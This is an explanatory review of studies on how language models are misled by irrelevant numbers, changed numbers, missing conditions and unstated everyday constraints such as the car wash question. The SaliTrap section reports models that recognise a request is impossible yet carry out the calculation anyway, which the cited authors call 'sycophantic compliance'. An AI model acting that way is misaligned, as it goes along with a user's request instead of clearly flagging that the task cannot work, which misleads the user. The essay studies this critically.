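Shi and colleagues also report that code-davinci-002 solved every version of only 6 of the 100 original problems. This measure is strict because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. A model with a 98% chance of solving each version, and independent errors, would solve all 40 for only about 45% of the problems. The 6% therefore shows that distraction affected nearly every problem at least once, but a model could score this low without being distracted nearly all the time.

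An irrelevant sentence can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't use the number in it. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for $8 that lasts two months, and the model has to work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, which cost $48. The irrelevant sentence is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model took a bar to last 10 months, multiplied 8 by 10 and then by 12, and answered $960. With the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it ignored the 10 but also ignored the two months each bar lasts, and answered 8 × 12 = $96. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, likewise found with artificially generated problems that distractors affect both the choice of steps and the arithmetic.

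Irrelevant numbers did less harm when the sentence containing them was off the topic. With the chain-of-thought prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems when the extra sentence was off the topic and 63.1% when it fitted the story. It also solved fewer when the sentence mentioned someone connected with the story (68.3% against 76.6%), while the size of the number mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%). If the model had used every number it was given, a shoe size would have done as much harm as any other number. So it was separating relevant from irrelevant information to some extent, but partly by resemblance. A sentence about Maria's neighbour and her shopping looks more like part of a problem about Maria's soap than a sentence about shoes does.

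When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each problem from the model, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Taking the most common of the 20 answers raised the score from 72.4% to 88.1%.

### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple, is the best-known and most disputed work on this subject. Before testing distractors, the researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This produced 5,000 new problems that require the same steps as the originals. Since GSM8K is public, its problems may have been in models' training data, and a model that has memorized an answer will do worse when the numbers change.

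Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, along with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the scores on the 50 new sets, though for some, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the difference was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The gap between a model's best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason.

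Chance alone would produce much of that variation. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem. Its score on a set of 100 then has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 16 points. The gap would be smaller if some templates were much harder than others. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, an essay that grew out of a reply to the Apple paper, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) call for more rigorous analysis in this field, where much is open to interpretation.

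Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. For each model they fitted an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × v

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a represents how hard each template is, and v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. If b is clearly below zero, the new versions are harder for the model even after allowing for differences between templates. Refitting the equation 2,000 times on random selections of the templates showed how far b could vary by luck. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

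Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the new problems tend to be larger than in GSM8K, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep them similar. When they added number size to the equation, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or had the models write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic, the effect was no longer significant under any alternative prompt for five of the eight models.

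A non-significant drop may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect small effects. Strikingly, 21 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. But all 25 faced the same 100 original problems, so if those happen to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model will show a drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer by adding conditions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Scores fell with each added condition, and fell faster as more were added. But these conditions affect the answer, so they make the problems harder, and the researchers note that one extra condition may add more than one step.

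Changing the numbers in a standard problem can reveal a remembered answer or weak arithmetic, but it cannot show whether the solver pictured the situation or used a shortcut, because the problem is still a standard one.

### How much of the difficulty is arithmetic?

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to measure the arithmetic separately. They turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 1,000 times with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 times with numbers from 1 to 9,999, producing a set of half a million problems called GSM-ALT. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the six open models they tested, solved 97.2% of the original problems, 88.8% of the small-number versions and 52.1% of the large-number versions.

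To find out why, they had another language model rewrite each solution with letters in place of numbers. In one problem, Fabian buys x kilograms of apples at z dollars per kilogram and y packs of sugar, each costing p dollars less than a kilogram of apples. The right formula is x × z + (z − p) × y. If a wrong solution turns into this formula, its plan was correct and only the calculation was wrong. Otherwise, the plan was wrong. The table gives the average share of all solutions with each kind of error.

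| Error | Original problems | Numbers from 1 to 99 | Numbers from 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation only | 3.3% | 17.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning | 9.9% | 14.1% | 19.2% |

Most of the decline is therefore due to arithmetic, which these models did without a calculator. A calculation error with four-digit numbers is not evidence that a model failed to represent the situation.

Reasoning errors also nearly doubled, although the reasoning required was the same. Similarly, Lawson and colleagues found that adults were more likely to add up irrelevant prices when the sums were awkward. But part of the increase may be spurious. The rewriting succeeded only about 90% of the time in a preliminary check, and when it fails on a solution that contains only a slip, the slip is likely to be counted as a reasoning error. With large numbers, 64% of all solutions were wrong, so failures in a tenth of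 those could move as much as 6 points from one row to the other.

Yang and colleagues also accepted problems in which an apple costs more than $1,000, because they wanted models to follow the stated conditions rather than common sense. GSM-ALT therefore tests whether a solver can carry out a procedure, and comparing the story with real life would not help.

### Five smaller kiwis

The Apple paper's second collection, GSM-NoOp, does bear on shortcuts. Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks to their templates that seem relevant but don't affect the answer ("no-op" is short for "no operation"). In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

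Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B worked out the 88 correctly, but the remark about size led them to subtract the five small kiwis, leaving 83, and they answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. Nothing in the story removes any kiwis, and the small ones still count toward the total, so someone who pictured Oliver's basket would have no reason to subtract them.

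Mirzadeh and colleagues often saw models turn irrelevant remarks into operations. For example, models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication. The researchers suggest that similar remarks in the training data nearly always called for an operation. A model can't learn when to leave a number out if it trains only on problems that need every number.

Every model tested did worse on GSM-NoOp. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the test, declined significantly. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication published on the forum LessWrong. These drops are far too large for the statistical objections to explain. Długosz and colleagues left GSM-NoOp out of their study.

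Worked examples generally helped little. The researchers put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, each without the irrelevant remark, so that the model only had to copy the steps with new numbers. Several models scored about the same as before, though a few that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. When the eight examples instead came from other problems, with solutions that ignored an irrelevant remark, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

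### Could the remark be relevant after all?

A reader could reasonably assume that the problem mentions the five small kiwis because they affect the answer, perhaps because Oliver throws them away. Pupils make the same assumption when they follow the classroom rule that every number in a problem has a use. The model may have counted the kiwis correctly and then subtracted the five small ones on the same assumption.

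In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this objection by giving three models 1,000 problems from the original templates. The models were the same version of GPT-4o as before, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Opus 4.6 wrote a new irrelevant remark for each problem, and 945 of the resulting problems were usable. On these, accuracy fell almost exactly as much as in the original paper.

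The replication then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each remark was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks truly irrelevant. With those remarks, the models scored between 0 and 2 percentage points lower than without any remark, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The replication concludes that the models had been making a sensible guess about what the questioner meant.

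Rejecting some of the remarks was clearly right. One was that 3 of Qasim's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which would change his total. An answer marked wrong on such a problem may well be correct, so a dataset with many such problems overstates how easily models are distracted. Nobody outside Apple can inspect the original GSM-NoOp, so we don't know how many it contains.

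Other rejections are harder to defend. GPT-5.5 rejected as ambiguous a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month" and another that bags had held 8 kilograms "last season". Most people would probably say that an old price is irrelevant to what something costs now. Yet GPT-5.5 accepted a remark that Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off in February as irrelevant, on the grounds that the question was about a later total.

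The judge, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model. If language models share a tendency to treat last month's price as relevant, GPT-5.5 will reject the remarks that mislead other models, and the remaining ones will look harmless. Opus 4.6 also judged the remarks and passed 36% of them, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. But Opus 4.6 was also tested on the problems, so it had already judged the remarks it ignored to be irrelevant. The two judges agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Having people solve the same problems would be a better check. If they also change their answers because of last month's price, the models' reading is a normal one.

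The sample was also small. A score of 95% on 117 problems has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a modest remaining effect could go unnoticed.

Still, the replication shows that a frontier model from early 2026 can ignore a plainly irrelevant number, such as a discount for buying 50 or more when the customer buys fewer. It doesn't settle how models handle remarks like the one about the kiwis, where the text strictly determines the answer but a cooperative reader may suspect the remark is there for a reason. Models released after March 2026 may handle such remarks differently.

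### Cutting a condition out of a problem

When a problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, the correct response is to say that the question can't be answered. The missing number is much harder to spot when the problem otherwise looks complete than in the question about the captain's age.

Several groups have made unanswerable problems by removing a condition from existing ones. In 2024, for instance, Sun and colleagues had people rewrite published problems into 2,600 unanswerable ones. Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, objects that models may know the originals from training and that this method gives little control over the problems' structure. He therefore wrote a program that generates problems from scratch.

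The program starts with a tree in which each node is the price of a dish and each line between two nodes is a condition relating the two prices. One more condition gives the price at the root. To find any other price, the solver follows the path from the root and does one calculation per line. Prices are whole numbers from 5 to 15 dollars, and the multipliers never exceed 3, so the arithmetic stays easy.

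Ouyang's example has four dishes:

- A burger costs $14.
- Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers.
- Three pies cost $12 less than three burgers.
- A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs.

Three eggs cost 2 × 14 − 4 = 24 dollars, so one egg costs $8, and the sandwich costs 3 × 8 − 13 = 11 dollars. The pies are a distractor.

The program makes the problem unanswerable by cutting one line on the path to the sandwich, here the one between burgers and eggs. The only remaining fact about the sandwich is that it costs $13 less than three eggs. If an egg costs $7, the sandwich costs $8, and if an egg costs $9, the sandwich costs $14. The text still contains plenty of numbers, and a solver can still work out that a pie costs $10, but burgers and pies are no longer connected to the sandwich.

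Ouyang generated 500 unanswerable problems for each setting. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient, an option the pupils in Grenoble were not explicitly given. The table shows how often the models gave a price anyway. Depth is the number of conditions on the path from the root to the dish in question, before the cut.

| Depth | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
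|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.6% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 82.8% | 18.0% | 25.2% |
| 6 | 63.4% | 88.4% | 47.4% | 19.2% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% | 25.6% |

Difficulty with algebra doesn't fully explain the models' failures. At depth 8, GPT-4o solved 84% of the matching problems with nothing missing, but recognised only 36% of the unanswerable ones. o3-mini, the only reasoning model tested, solved all the complete problems.

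Ouyang then varied the structure to see what led GPT-4o to invent an answer. It did so more often when the path was longer, when the problem included dishes irrelevant to the question, and when names were longer, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" instead of "a burger", which allow the same dish to appear at two restaurants with two prices. With a path of eight conditions, GPT-4o invented a price in over 60% of cases when the cut was around the middle, and in less than half when it was close to either end. This may be because a cut near the end leaves one short chain of conditions, whereas a cut in the middle leaves two long ones that both look as if they lead to an answer.

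### Losing track and filling in

The two OpenAI models seem to have failed in different ways. In one answer, GPT-4o correctly set up separate symbols for the price of a fruit tart at Taste Good Cuisine and at Urban Plate. Several lines later it used one price in an equation about the other, which filled in the missing information and gave $6 for a burger. This is more like a misreading than direct translation, because GPT-4o had written out which price belonged to which restaurant and then mixed them up. Errors of this kind would also explain why long paths and longer names caused trouble.

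o3-mini did something else. In one problem, a pizza and three lasagnas at Taste Good Cuisine cost $48. At Urban Plate, a lasagna costs $6, and three lasagnas and three pizzas cost $63. The question is the price of a lasagna at Taste Good Cuisine. From the Urban Plate prices, o3-mini worked out that a pizza there costs $15. It then wrote that puzzles like this commonly assume that a dish costs the same everywhere, used $15 for the other restaurant's pizza too, and got (48 − 15) / 3 = 11 dollars for the lasagna. By the same assumption, the lasagna should have cost $6.

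Ouyang read 20 of o3-mini's invented answers at depth 2, and all of them rested on this assumption. The model's remark about what such puzzles assume is close to a classroom rule. In at least some of the answers, the model noted that there were too few equations and carried on anyway, much like the older pupils in Grenoble who doubted that the captain's age could be found but still calculated it.

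A further experiment supports this interpretation. Ouyang put six solved problems in the prompt, three answerable and three not. o3-mini's rate of invented answers fell to between 2.4% and 3.6% at every depth. GPT-4o's rate changed much less, and at depth 8 it still invented a price in 51% of cases. So o3-mini could nearly always detect that information was missing but needed the examples to show that declining was acceptable, while GPT-4o often failed to detect that anything was missing.

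Both models are old by now (o3-mini dates from January 2025), so these rates tell us little about the models of 2026.

Half of the examples ended in "unknown", which could also lead a model to decline problems that do have an answer. Ouyang tested the complete problems only without examples, so we can't tell whether the examples made o3-mini better at noticing missing information or just more inclined to give up.

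## What happens when the deciding fact is left unsaid?

The planks problem does not state the fact that rules out the obvious answer, and the solver is expected to know it. Such a fact is called an unstated constraint.

A model may remember the answers to classic problems like this, but in February 2026 a new one appeared on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to Heejin Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

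The question involves a distance but no calculation, so it is only loosely a word problem. It still works like the planks problem. A noticeable quantity, the 50 metres, brings to mind a familiar routine, walking short distances, but a fact about the situation makes that routine useless.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models using software from Opper, a company that connects developers to many models. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of them chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

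| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

The share of correct answers barely changed between the two tests, from 21% on the first run to 20% (106 out of 530) on the ten later ones, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Repeating the test mainly showed which models had answered correctly by luck the first time.

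The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a surprising inclusion because it is a small, older model, and the larger, newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only four out of ten. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a model took the car into account, because a model that leans towards driving for any other reason would also get one.

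Wunderlich also concludes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that, because a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

Opper had Rapidata, a firm that collects human feedback, show the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more, and remarks that GPT-5, with seven out of ten, is about as reliable as the average human. But seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The two figures also measure different things, because GPT-5 answered ten times and each person answered only once. The 71.5% could consist entirely of people who would choose "drive" every time.

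The other 28.5% may well know how a car wash works. People who tap one of two buttons with nothing at stake can easily answer from the distance alone. Similarly, the adults who told Lawson and colleagues how much dirt there is in an empty box presumably knew what "empty" means.

### Is the question unclear?

Some people blamed the question. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". A reasonable argument for the complaint is that nobody taking a car to be washed would normally wonder whether to walk, so a cooperative listener might suspect that the car is already there, or that the person has another errand at the car wash. The same kind of guess could lead a reader to subtract the five small kiwis.

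However, the person says they want to wash the car. Each alternative reading adds something the text doesn't mention, and the idea that the car is already at the car wash fits badly with the option of driving there. The models' stated reasons didn't usually suggest such a reading either. According to Wunderlich, the wrong answers were about saving fuel, protecting the environment and the short distance. One possible exception came from Claude Opus 4.5, which advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

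Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky, two IBM researchers interviewed by IBM Think, both thought that users would soon tire of an assistant that constantly asked what they meant. Danilevsky sees the question as a test of whether a model can work out a user's intention. That is a fair description, but here the user states the intention in the first sentence.

When Li and colleagues assembled a later set of questions, they kept a scenario only if at least four out of five human judges agreed on the right action. Their own car wash scenario failed this validation. It's unclear whether this supports the critics, because Li and colleagues don't say which version of the scenario failed or why. In one version the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, and the judges also rated how natural the wording was. One question that did pass was about whether to walk across the street to have new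 tyres put on a car. The average model chose "drive" only 46% of the time on that question, so unclear wording can't be the whole explanation.

The original question has become less useful as a test. Danilevsky said it no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit. This was premature for most models. In *I want to wash my car*, a later Opper poll with the same wording, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking. But in another Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose to drive and mentioned the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. A correct answer from a recent model may therefore come from text about the question.

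### Common sense in word problems

The difficulty was known before 2026. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, Davis (2023) described "commonsense word problems", which combine mathematics with the basic understanding of daily life that everyone past early childhood shares. In one of his examples, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and then she gives him back exactly half of her pennies. How much does George have now?

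George starts with 92 cents. The only way he can make 31 cents is with a quarter and six pennies, and giving these to Harriet leaves him with 61 cents. Harriet now has ten pennies and returns half of them, so George ends up with 66 cents. The solver has to know without being told that something you give away becomes the other person's property. A solver who overlooks this and halves only the four pennies Harriet had at the start gets 63 cents.

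In a second example, someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylinder 8 cm across, then places a solid rock cube, 4 cm on a side, on the bottom. How high is the water? Dividing the volume of water by the area of the base gives 200 / (π × 4²), or about 3.98 cm. But rock and water can't occupy the same space, so the cube pushes the water up. Adding the cube's 64 cubic centimetres gives 264 / (π × 4²), or about 5.25 cm. This is more than 4 cm, so the water covers the cube, as the calculation assumed.

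Davis reported that at the end of 2022 no AI system could solve such problems reliably. AI systems can now reliably solve at least the easier ones. His explanation of why people overlook the difficulty has held up better. The common sense these problems require is so obvious to people that they don't notice using it, and all the effort seems to go into the mathematics. He also pointed out that researchers often test AI with exams designed for students, which take basic abilities for granted. It is safe to assume that a student who can do long division knows what giving means, but researchers have to check whether a language model does.

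Commenters on Hacker News connected the car wash question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The relevant version of the problem is how a reasoner can tell which unstated facts matter. A trip to the car wash also requires fuel in the tank, an open road and a car wash that hasn't closed for the day, and nobody can list every such condition before answering. A situation model is supposed to make the list unnecessary. Someone who imagines arriving at the car wash on foot will notice that the car isn't there.

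### How far does the failure extend?

A single question about a car wash can't show whether models miss unstated constraints in general or only in that situation. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Its 142 core questions each combine a misleading cue with an unstated constraint. The cue may be that an option is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right, such as "gas station" for a tyre problem. The other prompts include versions with the constraint removed or with a stronger or weaker cue.

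Fourteen models answered every question ten times in their own words. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers, including its own, and was given the correct solution and the constraint for each question. It agreed with two human graders 89.7% of the time. On the 142 core questions, the models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The table shows how the average varied with the kind of constraint.

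| Constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The object must be at the destination | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or a time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | A gas station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | Nobody should drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

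Most of these models can clearly supply facts that the text leaves out, but their accuracy varies with the kind of fact. GPT-5.4 was right in 99.4% of cases when the means couldn't do the job, but in only 60.6% when an object had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. Llama 4 Scout scored 95.9% on violated preconditions and 29.4% on objects that had to be present. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, scored 91.1% on the car wash type and did worst on problems about steps and time windows.

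Questions about an object that has to be present may be harder because the other types contain stronger hints. A sofa sounds heavy and a flat tyre sounds like trouble, but nothing about washing a car suggests an obstacle. The comparison between types is also not quite fair, because questions about an object that has to be present use only closeness or speed as the misleading cue, and questions with closeness as the cue were the hardest overall, at 74.0%.

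Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In one scenario, the car wash is 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. The constraint applies at every distance, so a solver who decided by it alone would do equally well on all three versions.

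The models didn't necessarily notice the car more often when the car wash was further away. Two miles is a good reason to drive almost anywhere, so a model can get the weak version right without considering the car. Another flaw is that the three car wash versions Li and colleagues print no longer mention washing a car. They state how far away the car wash is and ask whether to walk or drive, and the answer key says "drive". The complaint about missing information is justified for these versions, but not for the original question.

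Li and colleagues stress a more general weakness in the core questions. A model could score highly by always recommending the more cautious option, without considering any constraint. They therefore built matched pairs of questions, one with a constraint and one without.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports a similar result for eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. The models averaged 40.0% in the category modelled on the car wash question, which was one of the two hardest. One of its questions is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of the questions in this category right, so the other six models averaged about 53%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. The eight models averaged 81.7% in another category, where the obvious arithmetic gives the wrong answer.

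These percentages are rough because each category has only five questions. The text mentions ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but did not test any people, and at least one official answer is debatable. When a boat needs repairs and the dock is 100 metres along the shore, the official answer is to sail there, but sailing a boat that needs repairs may be unwise.

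### Carrying sand in a funnel

The questions so far contain at most one or two numbers. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined unstated constraints with text that invites a calculation. Their collection, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests, originally written in Chinese, that nobody could carry out. The requests contain about six numbers on average.

In one problem, a landscaping project needs 300 kilograms of sand from a yard 120 metres away. Workers carry the sand in a funnel whose outlet is 6 cm wide and has to stay open. Each load is at most 8 kilograms, each trip costs 8 yuan, and a worker takes 60 steps a minute, each 70 cm long. How many trips are needed, what do they cost, and how many people should do the work to finish it in an hour?

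The sand runs straight out of the funnel, so the job can't be done this way, but a solver who misses this can still calculate an answer. Dividing 300 by 8 gives 37.5, which the solver sensibly rounds up to 38 trips, as the bus problem requires, at a cost of 304 yuan. A worker who covers 42 metres a minute needs 5.7 minutes for the 240-metre round trip and can make ten trips in an hour, so four workers are enough.

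The requests fall into four groups:

- A tool lacks a property that the task requires, like the funnel (195 requests).
- The surroundings stop something from working, as when an expedition plans to use compasses in a very strong magnetic field (164).
- The plan reverses time or relies on an ability that no body has, as when a student wants to study harder the day after tomorrow to improve the score of an exam already marked (301).
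- Someone offers a lookalike that the rules don't accept, such as game tokens from an amusement park at a supermarket checkout (485).

A language model then judged each answer, including any visible chain of thought, and checked the first 30% of the text for signs that the answering model had recognised the problem. If the model recognised it early and declined for the right reason, the answer counted as avoiding the trap. If it recognised the problem early but did the planning or calculation anyway, Wu and colleagues labelled the answer "sycophantic compliance". The answer was "hijacked" if the model recognised the problem only after starting to work with the numbers, and a "hard fail" if it never raised the problem. A fifth label covered refusals that showed no understanding.

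These rules are so strict that a model gets no credit if it calculates 38 trips and then warns that the funnel won't hold any sand, even though the warning reaches the user before they buy the funnel.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of its answers. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5%, eight models were below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. All 12 models failed on 207 of the requests. On average, missing properties of tools and unsuitable surroundings were harder than the other two groups, though GPT-5.5 did best on the tools.

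These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for their difficulty, as they acknowledge. After experts had written some examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced many more and judged four models' answers to them. A request that read naturally and made a model fail went into the collection. If the model spotted the problem, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the request to hide it better. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, are among the 12 that Wu and colleagues then tested. The researchers also kept up to five versions of the same basic idea, so the 1,145 requests may come from as few as 229 ideas. No people took the test, and a text this full of prices and step lengths might well mislead many of them too.

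### Do more numbers cause more failures?

Wu and colleagues found that when requests contained more numbers, the models avoided fewer traps and were hijacked more often. This held within each of the four groups. The researchers' interpretation is that each number draws the model further into the calculation.

The evidence is weaker than that, because the requests with many numbers are different requests from those with few, and they may also be longer, describe more complicated plans or make the impossible step harder to notice. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of distractors by inserting a sentence into a problem and leaving the rest unchanged. Measuring the effect of numbers on SaliTrap would require removing the prices, the step length and the deadline from the funnel request one at a time.

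### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

Wu and colleagues also report how often models complied after recognising the problem. Their figure for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is 86.2%. It comes from this formula:

compliance index = C / (C + H)

Here C is the share of answers in which the model recognised the problem early but complied, and H is the share of hijacked answers. The denominator omits the answers in which the model recognised the problem and declined, which makes compliance look much more common than it is.

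The published numbers allow a correction. For GLM-5.1, C is 44.0% and the index is 86.2%, so H is 44.0 × (1 / 0.862 − 1), or about 7.0%. The model avoided the trap in 27.1% of its answers. It therefore recognised the problem in 27.1 + 44.0 + 7.0 = 78.1% of its answers and complied in about 56% of those (44.0 / 78.1).

The appendix assumes that every answer has exactly one label, but GLM-5.1's hard-fail rate of 28.6% and the 78.1% add up to 106.7%. The sum exceeds 100% for all 12 models. The published hard-fail rates must therefore include the hijacked answers, even though Wu and colleagues define a hard fail as an answer that never questions the task. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that they do.

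| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Noticed late | Never noticed | Complied, as a share of all answers that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 19.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10.1% | 22.3% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 21.6% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 9.4% | 23.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17.4% | 42.3% | 28% |
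| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 9.3% | 42.5% | 58% |

Wu and colleagues write that GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 notice the problem only in "rare cases", but after the correction, both noticed it in more than three quarters of their answers. GLM-5.1 noticed it about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 (78% against 80%) but avoided the trap only half as often. These two models differed almost entirely in what they did after noticing. DeepSeek-R1 avoided the trap about as often as Kimi-K2, but it overlooked the problem much more often and complied less often when it did notice.

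A model may understand the situation and still comply. If it points out the hole in the funnel and then gives the number of trips, it may be offering both a warning and the requested answer, much like the doubting pupils in Grenoble.

### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

A solver can miss an unstated constraint in at least three ways: it may lack the fact, have the fact but not connect it to the question, or mention the fact and then answer as if it didn't matter. Education researchers are similarly unsure which of these explains children's errors, since some children may know too little about sawing.

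Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the car wash errors, at least in models that sometimes answer correctly. In some runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the car needs to be at the car wash, and in others, with the same prompt, that 50 metres is a very short walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even after mentioning that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) counted such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, the question came with a long set of instructions from a real product. Of 20 answers, two mentioned that the car has to be there and recommended driving, five mentioned this fact without recommending driving, and four recommended driving without mentioning it. The sample is tiny, and a program classified the answers by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed unusual wording. The result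 is still a clear sign that a model can mention a constraint without acting on it, or act on it without mentioning it.

Wu and colleagues tried to test the models' knowledge directly. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem early but complied, and prompted those models again in three ways. They hinted that the task might be impossible, told the model it was a trap, or dropped the original request and asked only about the underlying fact. The table shows how often the models then gave a fully correct response.

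| New prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Announcement of a trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Question about the fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the task suppresses it. This is probably right for the answers they tested, but it isn't surprising. They only included answers in which the model had already recognised the problem, so there was little doubt that it had the deciding fact. The experiment's new finding is that a change of wording usually stops the model from complying.

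The question about the fact alone is also easier than it sounds, because it states the fact that the model is supposed to supply. Wu and colleagues included in the question a sentence describing the impossibility, for example that a slotted spoon can't hold water, and asked whether it was true. They used no false statements, so a model inclined to agree with whatever it reads would pass.

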